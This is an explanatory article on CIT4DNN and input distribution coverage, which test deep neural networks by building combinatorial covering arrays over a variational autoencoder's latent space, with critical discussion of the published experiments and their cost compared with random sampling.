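# CIT4DNN and combinatorial latent-space testing of neural networks

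## What problem does CIT4DNN address, and what does it build on?

CIT4DNN is a method for generating test inputs for deep neural networks (DNNs), many-layered programs that learn from data to do tasks such as recognising images or steering cars. Swaroopa Dola, Rory McDaniel, Matthew B. Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa of the University of Virginia presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2024. It builds on combinatorial interaction testing (CIT), an older technique that covers every small combination of input values instead of every possible input. CIT needs a list of input variables, which an image does not come with, so CIT4DNN takes the variables from a second network that has learned to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Dola and colleagues (2024) report that the resulting tests are more varied than those of earlier generators, and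 that the method can also target rare inputs, which random sampling hardly ever reaches.

CIT4DNN grew out of Dola's doctorate, which Dwyer and Soffa supervised. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) presents CIT4DNN and a coverage measure, input distribution coverage (IDC), as parts of one testing framework. CIT4DNN also draws on research into combinatorial testing of conventional software that Dwyer did with Myra Cohen and Jiangfan Shi at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln in 2007 and 2008.

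### Why code coverage says little about a network

Test adequacy means that a set of tests is thorough enough. Testers can assess it from the program's code, usually by measuring the share of statements or branches that the tests execute. They can also assess it without looking at the code, by dividing the possible inputs into groups according to the specification and checking that every group has a test.

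*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) explains why neither approach carries over to DNNs. Dividing inputs into groups requires a specification, but nobody has written down which grids of pixels count as a handwritten seven, and training examples stand in for that definition. The inside view fails because it depends on some code being skipped. In ordinary code, an if-then-else statement sends each input down one path and skips the other, so a statement that no test has reached is a visible gap. In a DNN, every neuron computes on every input, so any single image executes the whole network.

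In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues, who built the testing tool DeepXplore, proposed a substitute called neuron coverage. A neuron's output is a number, and the neuron counts as active when that number exceeds a threshold τ that the tester sets. For a test set T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T, τ) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > τ for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

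Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold τ. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy network of six neurons in which the same activations give a coverage of 0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.17 at 0.75.

Several test generators of the time altered images to activate more neurons, because their designers assumed that higher neuron coverage meant better tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked this assumption on six image classifiers and two steering models. They started from two standard algorithms for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network err, and added a term to the optimisation that raises coverage by spreading activation more evenly across each layer. This gave them 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They then correlated coverage with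 the success rate of the attacks, which they used as a stand-in for defects found, and with automatic scores of how natural the images looked.

Out of 64 results on defects, 2 showed the strong positive correlation that the assumption predicts, and 33 were negative. For naturalness, the counts were 1 and 44. Higher coverage also tended to skew the networks' predictions towards a few classes. The authors describe their finding as a lack of correlation, not of causation. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless. The study dates from 2020 and used small networks, but by 2023 Dola and colleagues could cite seven studies that had found limitations in coverage measures based on a network's internals. Those limitations are a large part of why they returned to an approach that does not rely on the internals.

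### Covering small combinations

CIT takes that outside view. A system often has too many configurations to test them all. One with ten variables and five possible values for each, for example, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The tester therefore picks a small number t, called the strength, and requires only that every combination of values of any t variables occur in at least one test. A table that meets this requirement, with a row for each test and a column for each variable, is called a t-way covering array.

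A small example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has four variables that are either 0 or 1. There are 16 configurations in all, but five rows are enough for 2-way coverage:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns together contain all the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A few rows are enough because each row tests six pairs of variables at once.

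With more variables, each test covers more combinations at once. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and with five values each, a pair has 25 settings, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so two-way coverage needs at least 25 tests, and real arrays need somewhat more. Even 4-way coverage stays manageable. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* gives an array of 3,713 rows for ten variables with six values each. The five-valued system needs no more tests than that, or about one in 2,600 of its possible configurations, because replacing the sixth value with any of the others keeps every combination of the remaining five covered. For t-way coverage, the number of tests grows exponentially with t but only logarithmically with the number of variables.

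Dola, McDaniel and colleagues illustrate the idea with handwritten zeros that vary in two features, slant and stroke thickness. In this literature, a feature is a factor along which inputs differ. If the range of each feature is divided into 10 intervals, 10 tests are enough for 1-way coverage. The first test combines the first interval of slant with the first of thickness, the second combines the second of each, and so on. These tests include every interval of both features but only 10 of the 100 possible pairings. 2-way coverage requires all 100, which is every possible combination when there are only two features. With more than t features, t-way coverage requires fewer tests than covering every combination.

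The case for a small t is empirical. In *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, Kuhn, Simos and Kacker report that a single variable was enough to trigger 65% of the software faults in 15 years of medical device recall data, and one or two variables accounted for 96%. Faults in browsers, servers and databases were often more complex, but Kuhn et al. had seen no failure that took more than six variables. If t or fewer variables trigger every fault, then t-way testing is nearly as good as exhaustive testing.

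The "if" matters because a t that is too low can miss most failures. In one case from the same researchers, a set of conformance tests for how web browsers expose page events, exhaustive testing took 36,626 tests. A 4-way set of 1,818 tests found all 72 failures, while the 2-way and 3-way sets found 27 each.

All these figures come from conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 conditions from if and while statements in avionics software and found that the number of variables per condition had a distribution similar to the number of variables involved in a fault. This may explain why most software faults involve few variables, since most branches depend on only a few. A DNN has no such branches. Its mistakes may still depend on small sets of features, but the recall data give no reason to expect this, so evidence from networks is needed.

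### Constraints between variables

In most real systems, some combinations are impossible. For example, a car cannot be in gear unless the key is in the ignition (Dola et al., 2023). A covering array that ignores such rules contains tests nobody can run, and any valid combination that appears only in those tests goes untested.

Cohen, Dwyer and Shi use GCC, a widely used compiler, as one of their cases in *Exploiting Constraint Solving History to Construct Interaction Test Suites*. GCC's optimiser has 199 options and about 4.6 × 10⁶¹ configurations. Just 40 constraints between options rule out roughly a quarter of these configurations, which is far too many to list. Together, constraints can also rule out combinations of options that no single constraint mentions.

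Cohen and colleagues started from AETG ("automatic efficient test case generator"), a greedy algorithm that builds a covering array one row at a time. For each new row, it generates 50 candidates. Each candidate starts with the variable and value that appear in the most uncovered combinations. The algorithm then goes through the other variables in random order and gives each the value that covers the most new combinations. It keeps the best of the 50 candidates and repeats until every combination is covered.

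Their version, AETG-SAT, adds a check with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula. The formula combines the constraints with the half-built row. After each choice that involves a constrained variable, the solver determines whether the row can still be completed legally. If it can't, the algorithm undoes the choice and tries another value. Under the revised coverage requirement, the array must contain every t-way combination that can appear in a legal row, and no others.

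The first version of this, from 2007, increased the computing time needed to build arrays by more than 56% across three case studies. Each formula is the previous one with a single condition added, so the solver was repeating much of its work, and later work reused its earlier results. The journal version, *Constructing Interaction Test Suites for Highly-Configurable Systems in the Presence of Constraints* (Cohen, Dwyer and Shi, 2008), reports that the combined savings reduced computing time to 30% of that of widely used methods that ignore constraints, with no loss in the quality of the arrays.

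CIT4DNN adapts this algorithm sixteen years later, using code that Cohen shared with the group. The algorithm still skips combinations that no test can realise, but the constraints are now geometric instead of logical. The method still needs factors for the columns of the covering array.

### Encoder, decoder and latent space

The columns come from a variational autoencoder (VAE). A plain autoencoder, which is simpler, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder E turns an input x with m numbers (one per pixel, say) into a much shorter list of k numbers, and the decoder D turns the short list back into an input. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − D(E(x))‖. If the rebuilt images are accurate, the k numbers must contain most of the information that distinguishes one image from another. The space of these short lists is called the latent space.

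Such compression depends on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. Dola and colleagues illustrate it with dSprites, a set of artificial black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but only five features vary. The researchers trained a VAE with six latent dimensions on these pictures and changed one coordinate at a time. Five of the coordinates visibly moved the shape sideways or up and down, resized it, rotated it, or changed its type, and the sixth had no effect.

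A plain autoencoder can scatter its codes through the latent space in any arrangement, which leaves no sensible way to cut the space into intervals. The VAE imposes an arrangement. Its encoder gives each input a mean and a standard deviation in every latent dimension, that is, a small cloud instead of a point, and training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x from a latent point z drawn from the distribution q(z | x). The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far q(z | x) is from a fixed prior, p(z). Here the prior is a standard normal distribution in each dimension, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

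Once training has brought the codes close to the prior, a tester can draw k numbers, each from a normal distribution, and pass them to the decoder to get a new, plausible image. The tester can also compute the probability of any region of the latent space, because the formula for the normal distribution is known. Both CIT and the notion of a rare input depend on this.

A VAE's fit is never perfect. It may reconstruct images badly or match the prior only roughly. Outside simple datasets such as dSprites, a single latent coordinate need not correspond to a feature a person would name. Slant and thickness may share a coordinate, or each may be spread over several. Dola and colleagues accept this, but argue that dividing the whole latent space also divides the directions that carry the features, so combinations of features are covered even if no one can label them.

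### The step before: filtering out unrealistic tests

An ordinary program usually checks its input and returns an error if the input is invalid. A DNN usually has no such check and no error output, so a digit classifier will assign a digit to noise. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, used a VAE to examine how many of the tests that existing tools produce are invalid.

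They ran three generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight digit classifiers, four for handwritten digits and four for digits photographed in natural scenes. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same data as the classifiers scored each generated image by the probability of reconstructing it, and images below a cut-off counted as invalid. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid, including all of those from DeepConcolic.

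The invalid tests also inflated the coverage figures. For one small network, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore reached a neuron coverage of 0.692, and adding 100 invalid ones raised it to 0.808, so a tester who aimed for higher coverage would have been collecting invalid tests.

The remedy was to add the VAE's score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, so that the search favours images that are both likely to expose faults and probable under the VAE. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original DeepXplore on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on photographed digits. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Every test in the output was valid because the algorithm discards any image that scores below the VAE's cut-off.

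The cut-off is fairly coarse. For handwritten digits, the authors set it where it best separated digits from pictures of clothing, but an image can look unlike clothing and still not be a legible digit. They also chose their datasets carefully, because generative models sometimes give high probability to images from an unrelated dataset. For example, a VAE trained on the everyday objects in CIFAR10 can give high probability to photographed digits. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) reviews the wider family of such methods and says that they find more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee of safety.

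This kind of filter discards invalid tests but doesn't check whether the valid ones are varied. A thousand valid images of upright, thin-stroked zeros would all pass. The group therefore introduced IDC in 2023, which uses the dimensions of the VAE's latent space as the missing list of input variables and counts the combinations that a test set contains.

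## How can one measure whether tests cover combinations of features?

Before IDC, *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) counted combinations in a DNN's tests using the network's own neurons as the variables. It treated each neuron as either on or off, so two neurons in the same layer have four joint states. One form of its 2-way coverage is the share of all such states that the tests produce. A layer of four neurons has six pairs and 24 joint states. In the paper's illustration, four tests produce 20 of them, or 83.3%. Dola and colleagues object that this measure does not account for which joint states a realistic image could produce, so it is unclear what full coverage would be.

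Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, counted combinations in the latent space of a VAE. They trained the VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and divided each dimension into three sections of equal probability. They then counted how many of the 3⁸ = 6,561 boxes a test set reached. Test sets of a single digit reached between 14% and 30% of the boxes, and a set with all ten digits reached 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73% for each of these sets.

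The number of boxes multiplies with each added dimension, reaching the order of 10⁸¹ for some of the VAEs that Dola and colleagues use. Byun and Rayadurgam mention a t-way version in passing. IDC develops it and also handles unrealistic images, uninformative dimensions and impossible combinations.

### From images to a percentage

Dola and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on four test images for dSprites, a set of artificial pictures of shapes. A filter first removes images that do not resemble the training data. Their preferred filter computes an image's log-likelihood under a VAE, trains the encoder a little further on that image alone, and uses the increase in log-likelihood as a score. The increase is much larger for images unlike the training data. One of the four test images is entirely black, and the filter rejects it because its score exceeds the threshold of 40.3. Filtering 10,000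 images takes between 8,200 and 11,000 seconds, over 99% of the total computing time. A faster filter, ODIN, cut one run on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, from 11,047 seconds to 893.

The encoder then processes each remaining image, and IDC keeps only the mean in each latent dimension. The VAE in the example has ten dimensions, but five are noise dimensions, in which the mean stays close to 0 whatever the image. Dola and colleagues measure each dimension's average KL divergence from a standard normal distribution and drop any dimension where it is below 10⁻². If a noise dimension were kept, almost every image would fall in its middle intervals, and combinations with its outer intervals would always count as missing. The cut-off is a judgement, and one VAE for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, has a dimension above it in which 9 of the 20 intervals are unreachable, so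 no test set can score 100%.

IDC divides each remaining dimension into n intervals of equal probability. If Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, the intervals are

I_j = [Q((j − 1)/n), Q(j/n)), for j = 1, …, n

The example has n = 4, which puts the boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The two outer intervals extend to infinity. Each image becomes a list of five interval numbers, one per dimension, and IDC collects every combination of t entries that occurs in some list:

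IDC = (t-way combinations present in the tests) / (feasible t-way combinations)

For t = 1, the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20. The three images have 15 entries, 11 of them distinct, so coverage is 55%. Two more images can supply the nine missing intervals, because each can fill five. Dola and colleagues picked random points in the missing intervals, decoded them into images and reached 100% coverage.

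### The shell, and which combinations are feasible

IDC also ignores images whose codes lie at an improbable distance from the centre of the latent space. That distance can be too small as well as too large. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, but in many dimensions there is very little room near the centre. With k dimensions, the space available at distance r grows as r^(k−1) while the density falls as e^(−r²/2), so the distance of a random point from the centre has a probability density proportional to

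r^(k−1) · e^(−r²/2)

This is the Chi distribution with k degrees of freedom. It peaks at √(k − 1), which is 2 for five dimensions and about 7.9 for 63, the largest number of informative dimensions in the paper. The standard deviation is about 0.7 in both cases, so in high dimensions nearly all the probability lies in a shell that is thin compared with its radius.

The tester sets a target density d, the share of this probability that the tests should cover. The quantiles of the Chi distribution then give an inner and an outer radius that enclose that share. For d = 0.9999 and five dimensions, the radii are 0.25 and 5.22, and all three dSprites codes lie between them. Dola and colleagues suggest that 0.95 could be enough for a less critical system.

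A t-way combination is feasible if at least one point in the shell has the t chosen coordinates in the required intervals. For example, with five dimensions, 20 intervals per dimension and a target density of 0.9, the shell runs from radius 1.07 to 3.33. The outermost intervals start 1.645 from zero, so a point with all five coordinates in them is at least √5 × 1.645 ≈ 3.68 from the centre, which is outside the shell. A point with all five coordinates in the innermost intervals is at most 0.28 from the centre, which is inside the shell's inner radius.

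Dola and colleagues count the feasible combinations with a constraint solver, which checks whether the squared coordinates can add up to a value between the two squared radii. Since the prior is the same in every dimension, they count the combinations for one set of t dimensions and multiply by the number of such sets. The order of the intervals does not matter either, which reduces the checks for ten intervals and t = 3 from 1,000 to 220.

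This rule excludes no combinations in the paper's experiments, most of which use t = 3, 20 intervals and a density of 0.9999. Three coordinates in the outermost intervals put a point at least 2.85 from the centre, which is less than the outer radius of 5 or more. For combinations near the centre, the free coordinates can always be chosen to place the point in the shell. Some combinations become infeasible when the shell is narrower or t is higher.

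### Does coverage rise with variety?

The main experiment compares adding varied tests with adding many similar ones. It uses dSprites because the true features are known: three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis. Dola and colleagues started with images that had only some values of one feature. They then added either images with a new value or about nine times as many images with values already present. The number of images with a new value ranged from about 1,800 for an orientation to 24,576 for a shape. They measured 3-way coverage over five latent dimensions, each divided into ten intervals. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five dimensions and 10³ interval combinations for each choice, which gives 10,000 combinations. They trained each of three VAE designs ten times.

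In one case, images with the two smallest sizes had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.93%, while adding 221,212 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.16%. Before coverage levelled off, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant for shape, size and both positions, but not for orientation (p = 0.99). The paper's explanation is that a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so many "new" orientations add no new images. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known.

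This is good evidence that IDC responds to the variety of tests and not just their number. It is weaker evidence that IDC responds to interactions between features, because each varied addition introduced a new value of a single feature, which could also raise 1-way coverage. A better experiment would include every feature value and leave out only certain pairs of values.

A second experiment compared IDC with six measures based on a network's internals. Dola and colleagues started with the full test sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 and added as many as nine batches of 1,000 images from three test generators, after filtering. IDC rose by less than 1% in 5 of 25 cases. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons whose output on the tests exceeds their highest output in training, rose by less than 1% in 19 cases. Distance-based surprise coverage, which uses how far a test's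 activations lie from those of the training images, did so in 8. IDC was significantly more sensitive than the other four measures, but its difference from these two was not significant. On CIFAR10, the surprise measure responded more strongly than IDC to seven of the nine batches. A larger rise is not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows how much variety each batch added.

IDC was also compared with mutation testing, which trains many deliberately faulty versions of a network and scores a test set by the share of them it exposes. On Fashion-MNIST, the footwear and bag images alone reached 91.93% of the full test set's mutation score, but their IDC was only 25.17%, against 56.95% for the full set. Much of the drop in IDC is due to size, since footwear and bags make up 4,000 of the 10,000 images. If all combinations were equally likely, a random 4,000 images would reach an IDC of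 about 1 − (1 − 0.5695)^0.4 ≈ 29%.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between 3-way coverage and the number of misclassified images, across three classifiers and four VAEs for each dataset. They found the same on ImageNet. For each latent dimension, they built 20 test suites. The first held all test images in the first interval, the second added those in the second interval, and so on up to the full test set. Each suite contains the one before it, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images can fall. Suites grown by adding random images would show nearly the same correlation, so the result does not show whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults than another of the same size.

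Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to answering that, using the earlier measure that counts full boxes. They went through a large pool of images in random order, kept each image only if it reached a new box, and compared the share of failures with that in a random selection. The results were mixed:

- On three MNIST classifiers, 7–8% of the selected images caused failures, against 11–12% of random ones.
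- On CIFAR10, the rates were mostly level at about 11%.
- On three steering models, the selected images failed in 31–65% of cases and the random ones in 16–17%. The pool here came from different driving conditions than the training data, which favours a measure that rewards unfamiliar images.

On all nine networks, picking the images the network was least certain about found more failures than picking images by coverage did. These figures don't apply directly to IDC, which filters its inputs and counts smaller combinations, but they show why the size of the test set has to be held constant. For measures based on a network's internals, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, also lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

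### Are the axes features?

CIT assumes that each column of the covering array is a meaningful variable, but a latent dimension may not be one. Suppose slant and stroke thickness are independent and normally distributed, and a VAE learns one on each axis. A second VAE could learn the same space rotated by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate is the sum of slant and thickness and the other is their difference, each divided by √2. Its codes follow the same normal distribution, and a decoder that reverses the rotation produces the same images.

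However, the coverage differs between the original and turned axes. For example, four digit images in which slant and thickness always rise together might have the codes (−1, −1), (−0.3, −0.3), (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 1). With four intervals per axis, these images cover all eight 1-way combinations on the original axes. On the turned axes, the second coordinate is 0 for every image, so they cover only five of the eight.

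Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if a change in one true feature changes only one coordinate. For any prior with two or more independent dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to remap the latent space that leave its distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The original and remapped spaces generate the same images, so a method that uses only images cannot identify which one is disentangled. Something else has to favour the right axes, such as the design of the model or the structure of the data.

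The latent axes of a VAE are not arbitrary, at least on simple data, because the encoder gives each dimension its own standard deviation but no correlations between dimensions. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that this restriction pushes the axes towards directions whose effects on the image are at right angles to one another, much like those found by principal component analysis (PCA). On dSprites, *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that single coordinates line up with true features in VAEs with this restriction but not in VAEs without it.

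VAEs do not reliably learn disentangled dimensions. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods that included two of the three VAE types in the IDC experiments. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how disentangled the models were. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. For most methods, the encoder's means were correlated across dimensions even when codes sampled around those means were not. IDC uses the means, so some combinations that it counts as feasible may hardly ever occur.

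Dola and colleagues reply that the intervals divide the whole latent space, including any direction that carries a feature. This argument holds for full coverage, because tests in every box reach every region regardless of how the axes are oriented. But 3-way coverage requires only every combination of intervals for each set of three coordinates, rather than a test in every box. If a feature is spread over ten coordinates, three of them do not determine its value. The argument is therefore weakest when t is low, which is when combinatorial testing saves the most tests.

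Their other reply is that results varied little between VAEs. The dSprites trend did persist across repeated training, but the percentages varied considerably when the authors scored the same random samples of test images with four VAEs per dataset. The table gives each VAE's number of informative dimensions and, in brackets, its maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far its codes are from the normal prior.

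| VAE | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, smaller | 6 (0.080) | 4 (0.073) | 11 (0.126) |
| β-TCVAE, larger | 7 (0.093) | 4 (0.067) | 11 (0.136) |
| FactorVAE | 8 (0.046) | 8 (0.059) | 25 (0.087) |
| Two-Stage VAE | 9 (0.039) | 15 (0.021) | 63 (0.016) |

On all three datasets, coverage was highest with the Two-Stage VAE, followed by the FactorVAE. The authors recommend VAEs with a low discrepancy because they give "more sensitive" scores. If the codes matched the prior perfectly, each 3-way combination of 20 intervals would have a probability of 1/8,000, and 10,000 random images would cover about 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^10,000 ≈ 71% of the combinations, regardless of the number of dimensions. Codes that match the prior poorly bunch together and cover less. A higher score may therefore reflect a better-fitting VAE instead of more varied tests. A good fit also doesn't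 determine the direction of the axes, because rotated codes fit equally well.

None of the experiments checks whether two VAEs agree on which combinations a test set lacks. A tester would need to know this before filling the gaps. The user also has to choose the VAE. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines IDC and several other adequacy measures in one toolkit, but requires the user to supply a trained VAE for IDC. Two teams with identical tests and settings can therefore report different coverage if they use different VAEs.

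## How does CIT4DNN generate diverse and rare inputs, and at what cost?

IDC scores existing tests, while CIT4DNN starts from the combinations and generates images from each row of a covering array. The tester supplies a trained VAE decoder and four settings: the target density, the strength t, the number of intervals per dimension, and the number of tests per row. Dola and colleagues mostly use t = 3, 20 intervals and one test per row. The figures in the next few paragraphs are for their MNIST VAE, which has nine informative dimensions, with a target density of [0, 0.99].

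### From a covering array to images

CIT4DNN first computes the intervals and the radii of the shell, as IDC does. In nine dimensions, a shell containing 99% of the probability runs from radius 1.32 to 4.86. The outermost intervals end at the outer radius because no valid test lies beyond it.

The second step builds a radial constrained covering array (RCCA). Each column is a latent dimension and each entry is an interval, so a row describes a box in the latent space. Every box must touch the shell, and every t-way combination possible within the shell must appear in at least one row. Dola and colleagues build the array with their version of the greedy AETG-SAT algorithm.

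Nine dimensions with 20 intervals each give 20⁹ = 512 billion boxes. 3-way coverage requires only 672,000 combinations of intervals, 8,000 for each of the 84 ways to choose three dimensions. The array needs at least 8,000 rows, because each row contains only one combination for any three dimensions. CIT4DNN generated 14,658 tests, or one for every 35 million boxes.

Next, CIT4DNN picks a point for each row by drawing each coordinate from the part of the normal distribution within the row's interval for that coordinate. A box may overlap the shell only slightly, so the point can land outside the shell. In that case, a constraint solver finds another point in both the box and the shell. Such a point always exists because every row's box touches the shell.

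The condition on distance is awkward for a solver because it contains squares and a square root:

r_in ≤ √(z₁² + … + z_k²) ≤ r_out

As in IDC, Dola and colleagues avoid this by solving for the squares. If v₁ stands for z₁² and so on, the condition becomes linear:

r_in² ≤ v₁ + … + v_k ≤ r_out²

Because no interval extends across zero, the limits on each coordinate also give simple limits on its square. If a coordinate lies between l and u, its square lies between l² and u² when both limits are positive, and between u² and l² when both are negative. CIT4DNN records the signs of the original coordinates, solves for the squares, takes their roots and restores the signs. The solver returns any valid solution rather than sampling one at random, so the points it moves need not follow the normal distribution within the shell.

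Finally, the decoder turns each point into an image. The points cover every feasible t-way combination by construction, which Dola describes as 100% test adequacy. However, this guarantee applies only to the latent points. IDC would encode the images again, and the encoder may not return the points they were decoded from. Dola and colleagues do not report checking this.

An image made this way has no label, because it does not start from an existing picture. *LATTE*, a later method described by Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, starts from a real image instead. It encodes the image, moves its code part of the way towards an image of another class, and decodes the result. The new image should stay close to one whose class is known, but the tests cluster around the starting images and do not guarantee coverage.

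### A two-dimensional example

Dola and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two latent dimensions, four intervals, t = 1 and a target density of [0.97, 0.99]. The intervals p₁ to p₄ meet at −0.674, 0 and 0.674, and the outer two end at ±3.255. The target density excludes the middle 97% of distances from the centre, which leaves a thin shell far from the centre and another very close to it. The example uses only the outer shell, between radii 2.898 and 3.255.

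The four middle boxes are infeasible because even their farthest corners are only 0.95 from the centre. For the other 12, the algorithm returned six rows:

(p₁, p₁), (p₂, p₄), (p₃, p₁), (p₁, p₂), (p₄, p₃), (p₄, p₄)

The paper states that six rows are required, but four are enough: (p₁, p₂), (p₄, p₃), (p₂, p₄) and (p₃, p₁). Each row includes an outermost interval, which lets it reach the shell, and each column contains all four intervals. The six rows came from a greedy algorithm, which does not guarantee the smallest array.

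In the row (p₂, p₄), the first coordinate is between −0.674 and 0 and the second is between 0.674 and 3.255. Fewer than 1% of points drawn from this box land in the shell, and the one in the example is too close to the centre. The solver therefore needs two squares that satisfy:

- 0 < v₁ ≤ 0.454
- 0.454 ≤ v₂ ≤ 10.595
- 8.398 ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 10.595

It returns v₁ = 0.04 and v₂ = 9, whose square roots are 0.2 and 3. The first coordinate was originally negative, so the new point is (−0.2, 3). This point is inside the shell, at a distance of √9.04 ≈ 3.01 from the centre.

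### Reusing an array

An RCCA depends on the number of dimensions, the intervals, the strength and the radii, but not on the images. A tester can compute it once and reuse it for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of informative dimensions.

Shuffling the columns also produces a new valid array. All columns use the same intervals, so every set of t columns still contains all feasible combinations. The rows still touch the shell because the order of the coordinates does not affect the sum of their squares. In the two-dimensional example, swapping the columns turns (p₂, p₄) into (p₄, p₂), which gives a test in a different part of the latent space. A shuffle takes time proportional to the number of columns, while a new array would require another greedy search.

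Nine columns have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. For an MNIST row in which two columns have the same interval, Dola and colleagues count 362,879 distinct versions. The correct number is 9!/2 = 181,440, because swapping the two equal entries doesn't change the row, but this is still far more than a tester needs. A shuffled array covers the same t-way combinations as the original and adds new combinations of more than t dimensions.

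### What counts as rare

When the target density starts above zero, as in [0.97, 0.99], the published algorithm builds one array for the far shell and one for the near shell. The rarest range in the experiments is [0.9999, 0.999999]. In nine dimensions, its far shell runs from radius 5.95 to 6.81 and its near shell from 0.44 to 0.75, while half of all random points are within 2.9 of the centre. About one random point in 10,000 falls in either shell.

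An input is therefore "rare" if its distance from the centre is improbable, whether very large or very small. An image from the near shell has an almost average value in every latent dimension, so a person might well find it typical.

Scenes that people consider rare don't have to be at an unusual distance either. Dola and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. White trailers and bright skies are both common, but their combination is dangerous. A VAE might place such an image at an ordinary distance, where only the right combination of coordinates would produce it.

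The published test counts suggest that the experiments used only one of the two shells. On MNIST with a target density of [0.49, 0.99], nearly all 8,000 combinations for any three dimensions are feasible in each shell, so two arrays would together need at least 15,800 rows. The paper reports 14,668 tests, only ten more than for [0, 0.99], which needs a single array. The experiments probably used the far shell, because in the rarest range the near shell has too few feasible combinations to account for the 16,073 tests reported. The code should settle this, and ICSE's *Artifact of CIT4DNN* (2024) says that the code, trained models and configuration files are public.

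CIT4DNN covers ordinary inputs when its target density is set to [0, 0.99]. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing* (2025) overlooks this setting when it criticises CIT4DNN for focusing on rare inputs, which may not expose a network's weaknesses.

The distance constraint also distinguishes CIT4DNN from an earlier method that combined the same techniques. Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) built a t-way set of latent points for a VAE and decoded them into synthetic training data to replace sensitive health or financial records. They report that models trained on the synthetic data performed very similarly to models trained on the real data. Their method does not constrain the latent points' distance from the centre, so it cannot target a rare region.

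### Cost compared with random sampling

Dola and colleagues measured the cost on five image datasets. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (digits photographed in natural scenes) are for classification. TaxiNet contains runway images labelled with an aircraft's position and heading, and Udacity contains driving-simulator images labelled with steering angles.

The baseline draws random points from the normal distribution until they cover every 3-way combination or an hour has passed. In the table, "ordinary" means a target density of [0, 0.99], and "rare" means [0.9999, 0.999999]. A point is valid if it lies within the target density.

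| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Ordinary: CIT4DNN | Ordinary: random | Rare: CIT4DNN | Rare: random, after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 14,600 tests, 15 s | 100,000 tests, 137 s | 16,100 tests, 74 s | 1.5 billion points, 158,000 valid, 88% coverage |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 17,800 tests, 24 s | 99,600 tests, 172 s | 18,400 tests, 110 s | 1.3 billion points, 132,000 valid, 93% coverage |
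| SVHN | 30 | 29,700 tests, 95 s | 98,600 tests, 847 s | 29,700 tests, 481 s | 543 million points, 53,900 valid, 97% coverage |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 13,500 tests, 13 s | 97,100 tests, 124 s | 15,400 tests, 64 s | 1.7 billion points, 169,000 valid, 85% coverage |
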